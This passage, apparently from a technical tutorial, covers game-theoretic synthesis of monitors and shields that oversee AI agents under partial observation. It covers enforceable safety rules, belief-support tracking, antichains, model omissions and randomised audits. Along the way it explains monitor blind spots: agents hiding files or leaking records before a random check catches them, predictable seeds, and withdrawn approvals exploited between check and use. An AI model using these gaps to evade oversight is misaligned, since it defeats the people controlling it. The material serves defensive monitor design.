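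Early versions of the two-copy test also assume that the system never gets stuck and never takes infinitely many hidden steps in a row. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that the usual constructions generally fail without these assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, gives a counterexample to a 2011 test whose developers had said it needed no assumptions. They had also suggested adding an invisible loop wherever the system stops, but Zhang shows that this can change the answer. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a polynomial-time variant that needs neither assumption.

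The oversight game satisfies them automatically, since every turn has a next state and produces an observation. But this also lets the monitor in the game count turns. In another of Bollig's examples, the only sign of the error is a single step at which there is nothing to see. An observer that counts steps can detect this gap, but a real monitor that runs only when the agent calls a tool might miss it. The designer therefore should not model the agent's silent steps as turns that the monitor can count.

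Checking whether detection is possible is also harder when several monitors each see part of the system and at least one must become certain. Zhang shows that this check is PSPACE-hard, although Bollig's notes list it among the problems with polynomial-time tests. The two statements are compatible if the notes assume a fixed number of monitors, because the side-by-side test needs another copy of the system for each monitor.

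### Rules that a gate can enforce

A violation may also consist of something not happening, such as a confirmation never arriving. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a bad step can enforce only safety objectives. The monitor's decision can depend only on what has happened so far, so if a rule can never be broken at a definite moment, there is no point at which the monitor should stop the program.

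Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in 2005 that monitors they called edit automata can enforce more rules than a gate that must decide at once, because they can hold back actions and release them later. For example, a monitor needs this ability to enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment.

Ray works out exactly what such a gate can enforce. The theorem gives the gate correct answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data, but no other help with facts it can't see. It also assumes that at least one infinite history obeys the rule. The gate can then enforce the rule soundly and transparently if, and only if, the rule meets both of these requirements:

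- It is a safety objective.
- The gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise which finite histories are still free of a breach.

One direction of the proof is simple. A gate with the right memory tracks the history and blocks exactly the actions that would cause a breach.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety objective. Then some infinite history breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of it could have continued acceptably. At each step the gate has to allow the next action, because the agent may be following one of those acceptable continuations. The gate therefore allows the whole history, which makes it unsound.

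The payment rule is Ray's counterexample, because a confirmation could still follow any unconfirmed payment. Ray also shows that a randomised gate does no better, because it must allow the action at each step with probability 1 and therefore allows the whole bad history with probability 1.

Adding a deadline turns the payment rule into a safety objective, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the confirmation must be the agent's next action, the gate can refuse everything else until it comes. If the confirmation must come within an hour, the gate can track the time but can't stop it from passing or make the agent confirm. Basin and colleagues (2013) account for this difference by separating actions that a monitor can control from actions it can only observe. This is the controllability condition again, under which a monitor cannot enforce a rule if an event it cannot stop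 could break that rule.

Ray's theorem doesn't help the monitor in orders-old. If "did the engineer authorise this deletion?" is on the list of questions, the gate uses the answer. If it isn't, the same conflict remains. A rule is enforceable only if any breach occurs at a definite step and the monitor can recognise that step when it happens.

### Rules that nothing can break

Someone who writes many rules for agents would like a computer to check them for mistakes. A basic check is whether a rule is trivial, meaning that no finite history could breach it. A trivial rule is usually a mistake, because it will never cause the gate to block anything.

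Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program. For any given program, Ray constructs a rule that carries out one instruction at each tick and is breached if the program halts. The rule is trivial exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

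A gate can still enforce a rule like this by following the counters one step at a time and refusing any action that would complete a breach. But it is impossible in general to predict whether such an action could ever arise.

The check becomes possible, and is in PSPACE, if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and counters for different recipients are independent. A daily limit of 1,000 on transfers to each recipient meets these conditions, as do rules that require a login before access or forbid sending anything after the user revokes permission. A rule that refunds may not exceed purchases does not meet them, because it compares two running totals.

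Two simplifications make these limited rules finite. First, the computer can treat every total above 1,000 as 1,001, because a total that can't go down stays over the limit once it exceeds it. Second, the computer needs to consider only one recipient, because any history that breaks the limit does so for a particular recipient, and the transfers to that recipient would break it on their own.

### Requirements that no single execution can reveal

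Each of these rules judges a single execution, meaning one complete run of the system, as acceptable or unacceptable. Some important requirements don't judge executions one at a time.

Suppose an assistant serves two customers, Acme and Birch, and Acme's data must not influence the answers Birch gets. Birch asks for a quote and the assistant offers a price of 40. Nothing in this execution alone shows a violation, because the price might have been 40 whatever Acme's files contained. The influence is visible only when we compare this execution with a second one in which Birch asks the same question, Acme's files are different, and the price is 55.

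Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable executions, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of executions. Whether a system meets a hyperproperty therefore depends on all the executions it could produce. For an assistant that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, the requirement is that any two executions with the same inputs from Birch also give Birch the same answers.

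Showing the monitor more of the current execution doesn't solve this problem, because the missing evidence is in an execution that didn't take place. If a finite model of the assistant is available, the two-copy method can supply the comparison. The computer gives both copies the same inputs from Birch but different data from Acme, then searches for a reachable pair of states with different answers. Real language models often vary their answers at random, so a tester has to compare how often each answer appears over many runs, and the result is an estimate.

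Other hyperproperties need more than a comparison of two executions. One is opacity, which Bollig defines as requiring that an observer can never be sure a secret event has happened. Every execution that contains the secret must look the same to the observer as some execution without it. If the secret is a violation and the observer is the monitor, opacity means that no violation can be detected with certainty. This is stronger than a failure of diagnosability, which means only that some violation can escape detection.

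Deciding whether a system is opaque is PSPACE-complete, while testing whether violations can be detected within a given number of steps takes polynomial time. Two histories that produce the same observations, one with a violation and one without, are enough to prove that a violation can stay hidden for that long. To prove that a system is not opaque, an algorithm must find an observation that no innocent history could produce, which requires tracking every possible history at once.

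A gate can sometimes protect Birch by enforcing a stricter, ordinary rule, such as barring an assistant that has opened Acme's files from answering Birch in the same session. This is a safety objective, and the gate needs to remember only which files the assistant has opened. The rule keeps Acme's data from influencing Birch's answers if the data can't reach Birch's session by another route, such as shared memory. It also blocks answers that Acme's data would not have changed, so the gate gives up transparency.

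## Computing a monitor from the states it cannot rule out

When a monitor can do more than allow or block, an algorithm has to track the set of states the monitor cannot rule out, called its belief support. The usual method treats each such set as a position in a new game. The monitor always knows its current set, so the new game has perfect information and is easier to analyse. Reif used this construction for safety objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues proved that it works for any objective that depends only on what the monitor sees and does.

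### Building the new game

The monitor knows the initial state, so its first set contains only that state. After each move it updates the set in two steps:

1. List every state that the move could lead to from any state in the current set.
2. Keep only the states that produce the observation it has just received.

Let s be the current set, σ the monitor's move and o the new observation. Write post(s, σ) for the list from step 1, and recall that γ(o) is the set of states that produce o. The new set is

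s′ = post(s, σ) ∩ γ(o).

This set contains exactly the states the play could be in, given everything the monitor has seen and done. The update depends only on the previous set, the last move and the last observation, so the monitor can discard the rest of the history. The update doesn't use probabilities, so a state stays in the set even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being the true one.

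To build the new game, a computer starts from the initial set and works out the next set for every move and every observation that could follow it. It repeats this for each new set until no new ones appear. In each turn, the monitor picks a move and the opponent picks one of the possible observations. The opponent no longer has to pick a hidden state, because the set already includes every state that fits the observation.

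All states in a reachable set share one observation, so the set alone determines whether it counts as safe. The repaired deletion game therefore gives X, the state after a wrongful and unrecoverable deletion, its own observation. A game with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 reachable sets, and often far fewer.

The update changes slightly for a monitor that runs only when it sees something new, such as a tool call. In Bulychev and colleagues' version, the monitor keeps to its chosen move until the observation changes. The update then has to follow the system through any number of hidden steps, up to the first visible change. If the system could continue forever without a visible change, the new game also includes a transition from the set back to itself. A monitor computed this way doesn't rely on counting the agent's hidden steps.

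### Why a win in one game is a win in the other

The central theorem is that the monitor has a sure-winning strategy in the original game if and only if it has one in the new game.

Suppose the monitor can win the new game. In the original game, it keeps its belief support up to date and makes the move that its winning strategy gives for the sequence of supports so far. The true state is always in the support, and every state in the support has the same observation. The original play therefore has the same observations and moves as a play of the new game in which the monitor followed its winning strategy. The objective depends only on observations and moves, so the original play meets it too.

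For the other direction, suppose the monitor has a winning strategy in the original game. To play the new game, it takes any history of the original game that would have produced the sets so far and copies the move its strategy makes after that history. Any such history works because the monitor can't tell these histories apart, so its strategy must make the same move after each.

If the objective is a safety objective, the opponent cannot beat this copied strategy. To do so, the opponent would have to bring the new game to a set of bad states. Every state in a set is the end of some original history with the same observations and moves, so the original strategy would also have allowed a violation, which contradicts the assumption that it wins.

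The proof needs one more step for objectives about infinite plays. For each length, some original history matches the losing play up to that point, but these histories may not all belong to a single infinite play, as the proof requires. Chatterjee and colleagues arrange the matching histories as an infinite graph in which every state has finitely many successors. By König's lemma, this graph contains an infinite path, which is an original play that violates the objective.

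### Solving the deletion request by hand

In the orders-old game, the opening turn leads to A0 (authorised, no backup) or U0 (not authorised, no backup). The two states look the same, so the monitor's set is {A0, U0}. The monitor has two moves in which to allow the deletion if the engineer authorised it. Its options for the first move are:

| First move | Next belief support | Can the monitor still win? |
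|---|---|---|
| Allow | {D} or {X} | Not if the play reaches X |
| Block | {A0, U0} | No |
| Query the approval record | {A0} or {U0} | Yes |
| Back up | {A1, U1} | Yes |

Allowing the request at once leads to X if the engineer hadn't given permission. Blocking it uses up a move and leaves the set unchanged. With one move left, the monitor would have to allow the deletion if the true state is A0 and refuse it if the true state is U0. It cannot tell which state is true, so it cannot win.

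A query splits the set. If the search finds an approval, the set becomes {A0} and the monitor allows the deletion. If it finds none, the set becomes {U0} and the monitor blocks every further request. A backup does not reveal whether the engineer authorised the deletion, but the monitor can then allow it because "allow" leads to the acceptable state D from both A1 and U1.

Suppose the engineer can withdraw an approval without the monitor noticing. In the game, Player 2 may turn A0 into U0, or A1 into U1, during any turn in which the monitor doesn't allow the deletion. When the query finds an approval, the engineer may have withdrawn it since the search, so the set is {A0, U0} again. Only one move is left, and the monitor loses for the same reason as it does after blocking. Repeating the query under a later deadline wouldn't help, because the monitor could never rule out a withdrawal between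 the latest answer and its own action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The query would help again if the system could check the approval and delete the database in one indivisible step.

The backup still works. It leads to {A1, U1} as before, and withdrawing the approval only moves the play from A1 to U1, where the deletion is still recoverable.

### Working backwards from the violations

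The deletion game is short enough to solve by trying every move. For larger games, a computer can work backwards from the violations. Doyen and Raskin describe the procedure for a safety game of perfect information. Let T be the set of safe positions. For any set of positions W, let Cpre(W) contain the positions from which the monitor has a move that leads into W whatever the opponent does. (The name is short for "controllable predecessor".) The computer then calculates

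W₀ = T and Wᵢ₊₁ = T ∩ Cpre(Wᵢ).

Wᵢ contains the positions from which the monitor can keep the play safe for at least i more turns. Each round can only remove positions, so the sequence stops changing after at most as many rounds as T has positions. From every remaining position, the monitor has a move that is certain to lead to another remaining position, so it can keep making such moves forever.

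In the new game, each position is a belief support. The computer starts with all the supports that contain no bad states and repeatedly removes those from which every move can lead outside the current collection. For orders-old with fixed approvals, the bad states are X and the state in which the deadline for an authorised deletion has passed.

The first round removes {A0, U0} with one move left, because allowing could lead to X and any other move could miss the deadline. It keeps {A1, U1} with one move left, because allowing leads to D. It also keeps {A0, U0} with two moves left, because blocking, querying and backing up all lead to sets that were in the starting collection.

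In the second round, blocking no longer justifies keeping {A0, U0} with two moves left, because the set it leads to was removed in the first round. A query or a backup still leads to sets in the collection, so the second round removes nothing and the computation stops. The initial set is still in the collection, so a sound and useful monitor exists.

If the engineer can withdraw approvals unseen and the monitor cannot make a backup, the first round also removes the set that follows a successful query. The second round removes {A0, U0} with two moves left, because every move from it could now lead to a removed set. The third round removes the initial set, so no suitable monitor exists.

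### Storing only the largest winning sets

If a monitor has a strategy that wins whichever state in s is the true one, the same strategy still wins when the monitor can rule out some of those states. Every non-empty subset of a winning set is therefore also a winning set.

This saves a great deal of storage, because the computer only has to keep the winning sets that no other winning set contains. These sets form an antichain, a collection in which no set contains another. In *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin use antichains to run the backward computation without first building the whole game of sets. A set s passes a round if the monitor has some move σ such that, for every observation o, post(s, σ) ∩ γ(o) fits inside a set in the current antichain.

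An antichain often needs several sets, because combining two winning sets can produce a losing one. In the earlier example, a script is about to wipe one of three databases and the monitor has time to back up only two. The monitor loses if all three databases remain possible targets, so the largest winning sets are the three pairs. These pairs represent six winning sets, because each database on its own is also a winning set.

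De Wulf and colleagues give an algorithm for one round that tests the largest sets first. If a set fails, the algorithm tries the subsets that leave out one state, and it skips any subset of a set that has already passed. One round for orders-old, again with fixed approvals and one move left, goes as follows:

1. {A1, U1} passes, because "allow" leads to {D}. The algorithm doesn't need to test {A1} or {U1}.
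2. {A0, U0} fails with every move, so the algorithm tries {A0} and {U0}.
3. {A0} passes because the monitor can allow the deletion, and {U0} passes because it can block it.

The antichain for this stage changes from {A0, U0} and {A1, U1} to {A0}, {U0} and {A1, U1}. The monitor therefore needs to know at this point whether the engineer authorised the deletion, unless there is a backup.

A larger winning set means the monitor can rule out fewer states, so the largest winning sets show the least it must know to win. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) applies this to games where one player doesn't know how many opponents she has. Its algorithms compute the least she must know about that number at each point in order to win. A monitor might face a similar problem when the agents it oversees can start further agents.

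### Why the monitor needs memory

In a safety game of perfect information, a player can choose each move from the current state alone. A monitor with a partial view may also need to remember what it saw earlier, even for a simple safety objective. Suppose the monitor can read the engineer's channel and sees the approval there, and the agent asks to delete the database an hour later. The request looks exactly like one the engineer never approved, so the monitor can tell the two apart only if it remembers the approval.

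Doyen and Raskin illustrate the need for memory with three coins that Player 1 cannot see. Two show heads and one shows tails. In each round Player 1 names a coin, Player 2 turns it over, and Player 1 hears how many heads there are. She wants three heads and must never get three tails. If Player 2 isn't allowed to rearrange the coins, Player 1 can win by turning over one coin and, if that was the wrong one, turning it back and trying the next. Each time she turns a coin back, she hears "two heads" again, so a player who couldn't remember which coins she had tried would choose the same one every time.

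A small game by De Wulf and colleagues has a pure safety objective and shows how the backward computation reveals what the controller has to remember. The controller must play a in states 1 and 3, and b in state 2. One observation is compatible with both 1 and 2, and another with both 1 and 3. The computation goes through these antichains:

| Round | Largest surviving sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} |
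| 2 | {2} and {1, 3} |
| 3 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| 4 | No change |

The set {1, 3} survives the second round because a is the right move in both states. It doesn't survive the third because, after playing a, the controller may not know whether to play a or b next. The controller can win only if it can always work out exactly which state it is in from past observations.

For a safety objective, a monitor never needs to store more than its belief support, and it often needs less. De Wulf and colleagues build a monitor whose memory states are the sets in the final antichain, plus a starting state. After each observation, the monitor moves to any of these sets that contains every state it cannot rule out. For example, suppose it has found an approval for orders-old and then made a backup. It can store {A1, U1} and drop the approval, because the next move is the same with or without it.

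### Running the result as a shield

A winning strategy gives one move for each belief support, but several moves may be safe. A shield allows all of them. It consists of a tracker that updates the belief support at each step and a table that lists the permitted moves for each winning belief support. A move is permitted if every observation that could follow it leads to a winning belief support. The agent chooses from the permitted moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies this design to agents that learn by trial and error.

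For a monitor of an AI agent, the table lists the monitor's own moves. When the agent requests an action, the monitor lets it through if the current entry includes "allow", and otherwise makes one of the other permitted moves. The table for orders-old is short:

| Situation | Moves left | Permitted if approvals are fixed | Permitted if the engineer can withdraw approval unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
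| Request has just arrived | 2 | Query, back up | Back up |
| Query found an approval | 1 | Allow | None |
| Query found no approval | 1 | Block, query, back up | Block, query, back up |
| Backup exists, no query made | 1 | Allow | Allow |

The table doesn't permit blocking when the request first arrives because the monitor could then miss the deadline, even though blocking does no immediate damage. If the engineer can withdraw approvals, the table also excludes the query at the start, so the monitor never reaches the row with no permitted moves.

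The subset property also helps avoid storing a table with an entry for every winning set, which could be enormous. *Alpaga*, a tool by Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), stores a strategy as a list of triples, each with a set, a rank and a move. The monitor finds the triples whose set contains its current belief support and makes the move from the one with the lowest rank. When the objective requires progress, the ranks stop the monitor from cycling without making any. *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information* (2009) similarly pairs each set with a list of the moves the monitor may make there. The list shrinks as the set grows, because a move must be safe in every state the monitor cannot rule out.

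The tracker cannot replace the table, because it describes only where the system may be now, while the table also accounts for where each move could lead. In six simulated tasks, Carr and colleagues found that only agents with a shield always stayed safe, and that agents with just the tracker still made unsafe choices.

Designers can divide a large system into parts and compute a shield for each. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) do this in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, permitting a move only if every part's shield permits it. As long as the parts cover every state, the combined shield never permits a move into a bad state, but it can leave the monitor with no permitted move.

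Suppose a designer divides orders-old into an authorised half and an unauthorised half, with a separate shield for each. With two moves left, both shields permit blocking, because an authorised deletion could still go through on the next move and blocking an unauthorised one is always safe. After the monitor blocks, the shield for the authorised half permits only "allow" and the shield for the unauthorised half permits everything except "allow", so no action is permitted by both. The full computation avoids this because it handles A0 and U0 together from the start.

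Even a shield computed for the whole system can be too strict to use, because it treats unlikely states the same as likely ones. If the approval record were wrong once in ten thousand searches, a query would no longer rule out either A0 or U0, and the table would exclude it. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) met this problem in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, where they modelled a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The camera system confused so many positions that the shield had no winning set and blocked almost every run from the first step. Shields that used probabilities let some runs finish safely, but others failed.

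### When the model leaves out a transition

All of these guarantees depend on the true state being in the set that the monitor tracks. This holds if the model includes every transition the real system can make. If the designer leaves one out, the system can make that transition and reach a state that the monitor has ruled out.

Suppose the designer of the orders-old monitor assumed that approvals are fixed, but the engineer can withdraw them. The monitor queries the record, finds an approval and reduces its set to {A0}. The engineer then withdraws the approval, so the true state is U0. The monitor's table permits "allow" for {A0}, so the monitor lets the agent delete the only copy of the data. None of the monitor's observations conflicted with its model.

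An observation sometimes exposes the mistake. If the deadline left time for a second query and this one found no approval, no successor of A0 in the model would fit the answer. The tracker's updated set would be empty, which can only happen if the model is wrong. A sensible implementation would then stop the agent and call a person. But the tracker can't reliably detect the mistake, because a missing transition often leads to a state that the monitor can't distinguish from one the model predicts.

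Adding transitions that never happen is much less dangerous than leaving out real ones. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states remains valid in the real system if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains others. If real transitions are missing, the same guarantee is generally impossible. A designer who is unsure whether the engineer can withdraw an approval should therefore include the possibility. Adding transitions makes the sets grow, and the shield permits fewer moves, as when the query dropped out of the table. A requirement to reach some goal with probability 1 needs more care, because the monitor might then rely on an event that exists only in the model.

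Software can catch some omissions. If the designer lists no outcome for a move in some state, *Alpaga* by default sends that move to a losing state called SINK, so the computed strategy cannot rely on that move. This doesn't help if the designer lists one outcome of a query and forgets another. In the tool's interactive mode, the user plays the opponent by choosing observations, and the tool displays the monitor's current set after each one. A designer who saw {A0} after "approval found" would have a chance to ask whether the engineer could still change their mind.

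## Random checks and guarantees with probability one

A monitor computed from belief supports can follow a fixed rule, but an agent that knows the rule can predict every move the monitor makes. Some monitors do better by choosing their moves at random. A strategy is almost-sure winning if it achieves the objective with probability 1 whatever the opponent does. Chatterjee and colleagues give a small game that a player can win almost surely but not surely.

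The game works like an audit. In each round the agent hides a forbidden file in one of two folders, A or B. The monitor doesn't know which and has time to open only one. If the file is there, the monitor wins. Otherwise, the agent takes the file back and hides it again in the next round.

If the monitor follows a fixed rule, such as opening folders A and B in turn, the agent can work out which folder comes next and hide the file in the other one, so the monitor never finds it. A rule that reacts to earlier rounds fails for the same reason. But the agent has no certain way to escape either, because for any fixed sequence of hiding places, some sequence of inspections finds the file. Neither player therefore has a sure-winning strategy, whereas in a game of perfect information one of them would.

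If the monitor flips a fair coin to choose a folder, it has a 1/2 chance of finding the file in each round, wherever the agent puts it. The chance of finding it within n rounds is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ:

| Rounds | Chance that the monitor has found the file |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

This approaches 1 as n grows, so the monitor wins with probability 1. It doesn't win surely, because the coin could come up wrong in every round forever, but the probability of that is 0.

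The result holds only if the agent keeps hiding the file and the monitor's chance of finding it in each round doesn't shrink too quickly. An agent that hides the file once and stops escapes half the time. If the number of folders doubled every round, starting from two, the agent would have about a 29% chance of escaping forever. A game with finitely many states cannot represent such growth, so a designer who uses one assumes that the agent's hiding places stay limited.

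The agent must also be unable to predict the coin. Computers usually generate pseudo-random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. Chatterjee and Doyen classify as deterministic a monitor that uses these numbers, because the all-powerful opponent in these games can anticipate them. Whether a real agent can do so depends on whether it can read or reconstruct the seed.

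A monitor can combine random choices with strict caution. In Doyen and Raskin's game with three hidden coins, Player 1 wants three heads and must never get three tails. In the full version, after she turns a coin over, Player 2 may swap the other two. No fixed rule wins, because Player 2 can always keep the tail away from the coin Player 1 will choose next. Player 1 can instead pick a coin at random, which gives her a 1/3 chance of three heads. If she picks wrongly, only one head is left, and turning that one over would lose the game. She therefore turns the same coin back, which is always safe, and tries again. This strategy reaches three heads with probability 1 and never produces three tails.

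### Why random checks cannot prevent a first violation

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) notes that almost-sure winning and sure winning coincide for safety objectives. If some choices of a randomising monitor could lead to a violation, that violation shows in a finite history, so the monitor made only finitely many random choices before it, each with a probability above 0. An agent that makes the moves in that history therefore has a positive chance of causing the violation, which means the monitor does not win almost surely.

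So if a random monitor keeps the probability of a violation at 0, none of the moves it might choose can lead to one. It could replace each random choice with any one of those moves and be just as safe. Therefore, if no deterministic monitor can rule out a violation, no random monitor can reduce the probability of one to 0.

Suppose an agent leaks a customer record in one of two outgoing messages each round, and the monitor can inspect only one of them before both leave. If the monitor chooses by flipping a fair coin, it will catch the agent eventually, but on average one record gets out first. If it had only a 1% chance of inspecting the right message, an average of 99 records would get out first. Random checks are useful for finding out that an agent is leaking if the company can tolerate the early leaks, but they can't replace prevention if even one leak is unacceptable.

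The same limit applies to deadlines, because a deadline turns a goal such as finding the file into a safety objective. A monitor that flips the coin finds the file within ten rounds with probability 99.9%, which some designers may accept, but no monitor can do so with probability 1. The objective for orders-old also includes a deadline, so a monitor that can't win that game with a fixed rule can't win it with probability 1 by randomising.

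### When exact probabilities do not matter

Random events in the world can also let a monitor win almost surely when it cannot win surely. Suppose a backup job sometimes fails, and the monitor can see the result and try again. In the worst-case game, the job fails every time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1/2, the monitor gets a backup with probability 1, and ten attempts give it a 99.9% chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000, the monitor still gets a backup with probability 1, but it needs 6,905 attempts for a 99.9% chance.

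The same reasoning applies to any finite model in which the monitor always keeps some route to its target open. Suppose that from every situation the monitor might reach, some sequence of at most n random events leads to the target, and let r be the smallest non-zero probability in the model. Each block of n steps then succeeds with probability at least rⁿ, so the chance that z consecutive blocks fail is at most (1 − rⁿ)ᶻ, which approaches 0 as z grows. The monitor therefore reaches its target with probability one, and the sizes of the non-zero probabilities affect only how long it takes.

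*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) applies this to a system that must reach a goal with probability 1 and have no chance of reaching a bad state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a game with hidden states in which chance replaces the opponent.) A belief in this model gives the probability of each state. If a strategy wins from one belief, some strategy also wins from every belief with the same support, meaning the same set of states with nonzero probability. A designer therefore needs to know which events are possible, but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

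This saves the work of estimating probabilities, but the guarantee is crude because it sets no time limit. A strategy that reaches the goal after a thousand years still counts as a success.

Belief supports can also give wrong answers about long-run objectives. Suppose a service has a small chance of crashing permanently at each step, and the monitor sees the same thing whether it has crashed or not. After the first step, the support is always {running, crashed}. The service will crash with probability 1, but the support never changes, so an analysis that treats this set as "running" concludes that the service runs forever. Treating the set as "crashed" would give wrong answers in other games.

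Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, construct a similar counterexample with two states and a single signal. They then show that supports are again sufficient for large classes of POMDPs if the monitor repeatedly learns the exact state, for example by seeing each restart of a system that keeps restarting. This condition isn't enough in general for games with an opponent.

### When the belief support is not enough

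Even a simple search can require a monitor to remember more than its belief support. Chatterjee and Doyen show this with a game that can be retold with folders. This time the agent hides the file once, in folder A or B, and never moves it. The monitor scans one folder at a time, but a scan of the right folder finds the file only half the time. An unsuccessful scan therefore rules out neither folder, and the monitor's support stays at {A, B}.

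A monitor that can't randomise and chooses its move from the support alone scans the same folder forever, because the support never changes. If it always scans A, the agent hides the file in B. But a monitor that alternates between A and B scans the right folder every second time and finds the file with probability 1. The only extra information it has to store is which folder it scanned last.

The usual method misses this because it treats the support {A, B} as a single position, which ignores the fact that a scan of A can't succeed if the file is in B. From that position, a scan of A leads either to success or back to {A, B}, so repeating the scan appears certain to succeed eventually.

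Chatterjee and Doyen repair the method by adding a second set to each position. The first set, s, is the support. The second, o, contains the states in s for which the monitor still owes a chance of success. They call these obligations. In the folder game the sets change as follows:

1. At the start, both s and o are {A, B}.
2. A scan of A gives the monitor a chance of success if the file is there, so o becomes {B}.
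3. Another scan of A would leave o unchanged. A scan of B empties it.
4. The monitor then sets o back to {A, B} and starts again.

The monitor wins with probability 1 if it can empty o infinitely often. A computer can check this by solving a game of perfect information. Each state is outside s, in s only, or in both s and o, so n states give at most 3ⁿ positions. For 20 states that is about 3.5 billion positions, compared with about a million supports. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) extends the exponential limit on memory to long-run objectives, for monitors with finite memory.

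In the folder game, a monitor that picks a folder at random for each scan doesn't need the extra memory. Each scan has a 1/4 chance of finding the file, and ten scans find it with probability 94.4%. Alternating is slightly better, at 96.9%, because it guarantees five scans of the right folder. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes how randomness can likewise replace memory in a game where a player has to keep visiting two places. It also notes that researchers know much less about randomness in strategies than about memory.

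### Random choices that the monitor cannot see

Randomising removes the need for extra memory only if the monitor can see which move it made. It might not see this if a separate service picks the folder to scan and never reports its choice. The monitor's support then has to allow for every move the service might have made. If A is the set of moves with a non-zero chance, the update becomes

s′ = (⋃ post(s, σ) for all σ in A) ∩ γ(o),

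where γ(o) is again the set of states that produce the new observation o.

This is harmless in the folder game, where the monitor doesn't need to know which folder it scanned. Now suppose that each scan locks the folder, and the monitor has to unlock the same folder in its next move or the whole search fails permanently. A monitor that can see its own choices can still pick a folder at random and then unlock it. One that can't see them might unlock the wrong folder if it picked at random, so it has to follow a fixed rule. To alternate between the folders, it must then remember more than its support. Chatterjee and Doyen prove the general result with the same device, a game that forces a player to make each move twice.

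Their result showed that two earlier claims were wrong. Gripon and Serre (2009), in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, had argued that supports were enough for players who cannot see their own random choices, even if both players have a partial view. Chatterjee and Doyen, in their 2007 paper with Henzinger and Raskin, had made a similar remark without proof about games in which the opponent sees everything.

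### How much memory the monitor needs

Chatterjee and Doyen summarise how much memory a player may need to reach a target with probability 1. With the monitor as the player, their results are:

| The monitor's choices | Only the agent sees everything | Only the monitor sees everything | Both have a partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and it sees them | Exponential; the support is enough | None | Exponential; the support is enough |
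| Random, but it can't see them | Exponential; the support is not enough | None | Finite, but can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Not random | Exponential; the support is not enough | Can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials | Finite, but can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials |

"None" means the monitor can choose its move from the current state alone. A tower of exponentials is a number such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and in the worst cases the tower's height grows with the size of the game. If the monitor needs only a nonzero chance of reaching the target, it can randomise over all its moves and needs no memory in any of the three columns.

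A monitor that sees everything can need an enormous amount of memory if it has no source of randomness (the middle entry in the bottom row). This is surprising, because such a monitor seems to have the easier job. It can win more games by exploiting what the agent doesn't know, but without randomness, doing so can take that much memory.

Suppose a network assigns each job at random to server 1 or server 2, and only the monitor sees which. If the monitor opens folder A after an assignment to server 1 and folder B after an assignment to server 2, its choice is as unpredictable to the agent as a coin flip. But each inspection uses up one assignment. To make n inspections in a row while no new jobs arrive, the monitor must have stored the last n assignments, which form one of 2ⁿ possible sequences.

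In general, the monitor needs a stock of histories that look alike to the agent, and each imitation coin flip halves the stock. Chatterjee and Doyen's hardest games require several stocks at once, and adding one history to an earlier stock halves all the later ones. If the first stock must reach k histories, each later stock has to start with k × 2ᵏ to have k left. The largest stock has to reach 2 histories when there is one stock, 8 when there are two, 2,048 when there are three, and a 620-digit number when there are four.

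No real monitor could store that much, but the table also shows that a fully informed monitor with a source of random numbers needs no memory at all. A designer would need far less memory for a random number generator that the agent can't predict than for a deterministic substitute.

### Agents that do not know whether they are watched

An agent may also have a partial view, and it may not know whether anyone is watching it. Suppose the monitor has to set a program at the start of each round to watch either folder A or folder B. If the agent can see the setting, it uses the other folder every time, even if the monitor chooses the setting by flipping a coin. If the agent can't see the setting, the coin flip gives the monitor a 1/2 chance of finding the file in each round. Hiding the setting therefore raises the monitor's chance of eventually finding the file from 0 to 1.

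Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove that every game of this kind has one of three outcomes, when one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it:

- The first player can reach the target with probability 1, as when the monitor's setting is hidden and the rounds continue forever.
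- The second player can surely prevent it, as when the agent sees the setting.
- Each player can secure some chance of success, as when the setting is hidden but the agent hides the file only once.

The agent's ignorance never helps the monitor win surely, so it doesn't help with safety objectives either. An agent that doesn't know where the monitor is looking may be less likely to get away with a violation, but the monitor still can't guarantee that no violation occurs.

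The analysis also becomes harder. A monitor that sees its own random choices still needs to track only the states that are possible if it hasn't yet reached its target. But working out whether it can win now involves the agent's reasoning about the monitor. To keep some chance of escape, the agent may have to consider what the monitor could believe, as well as which states the system could be in. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert's algorithm takes doubly exponential time. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* shows that some strategies in these games need doubly exponential memory, and that the problem gets easier in some cases where one player is better informed.

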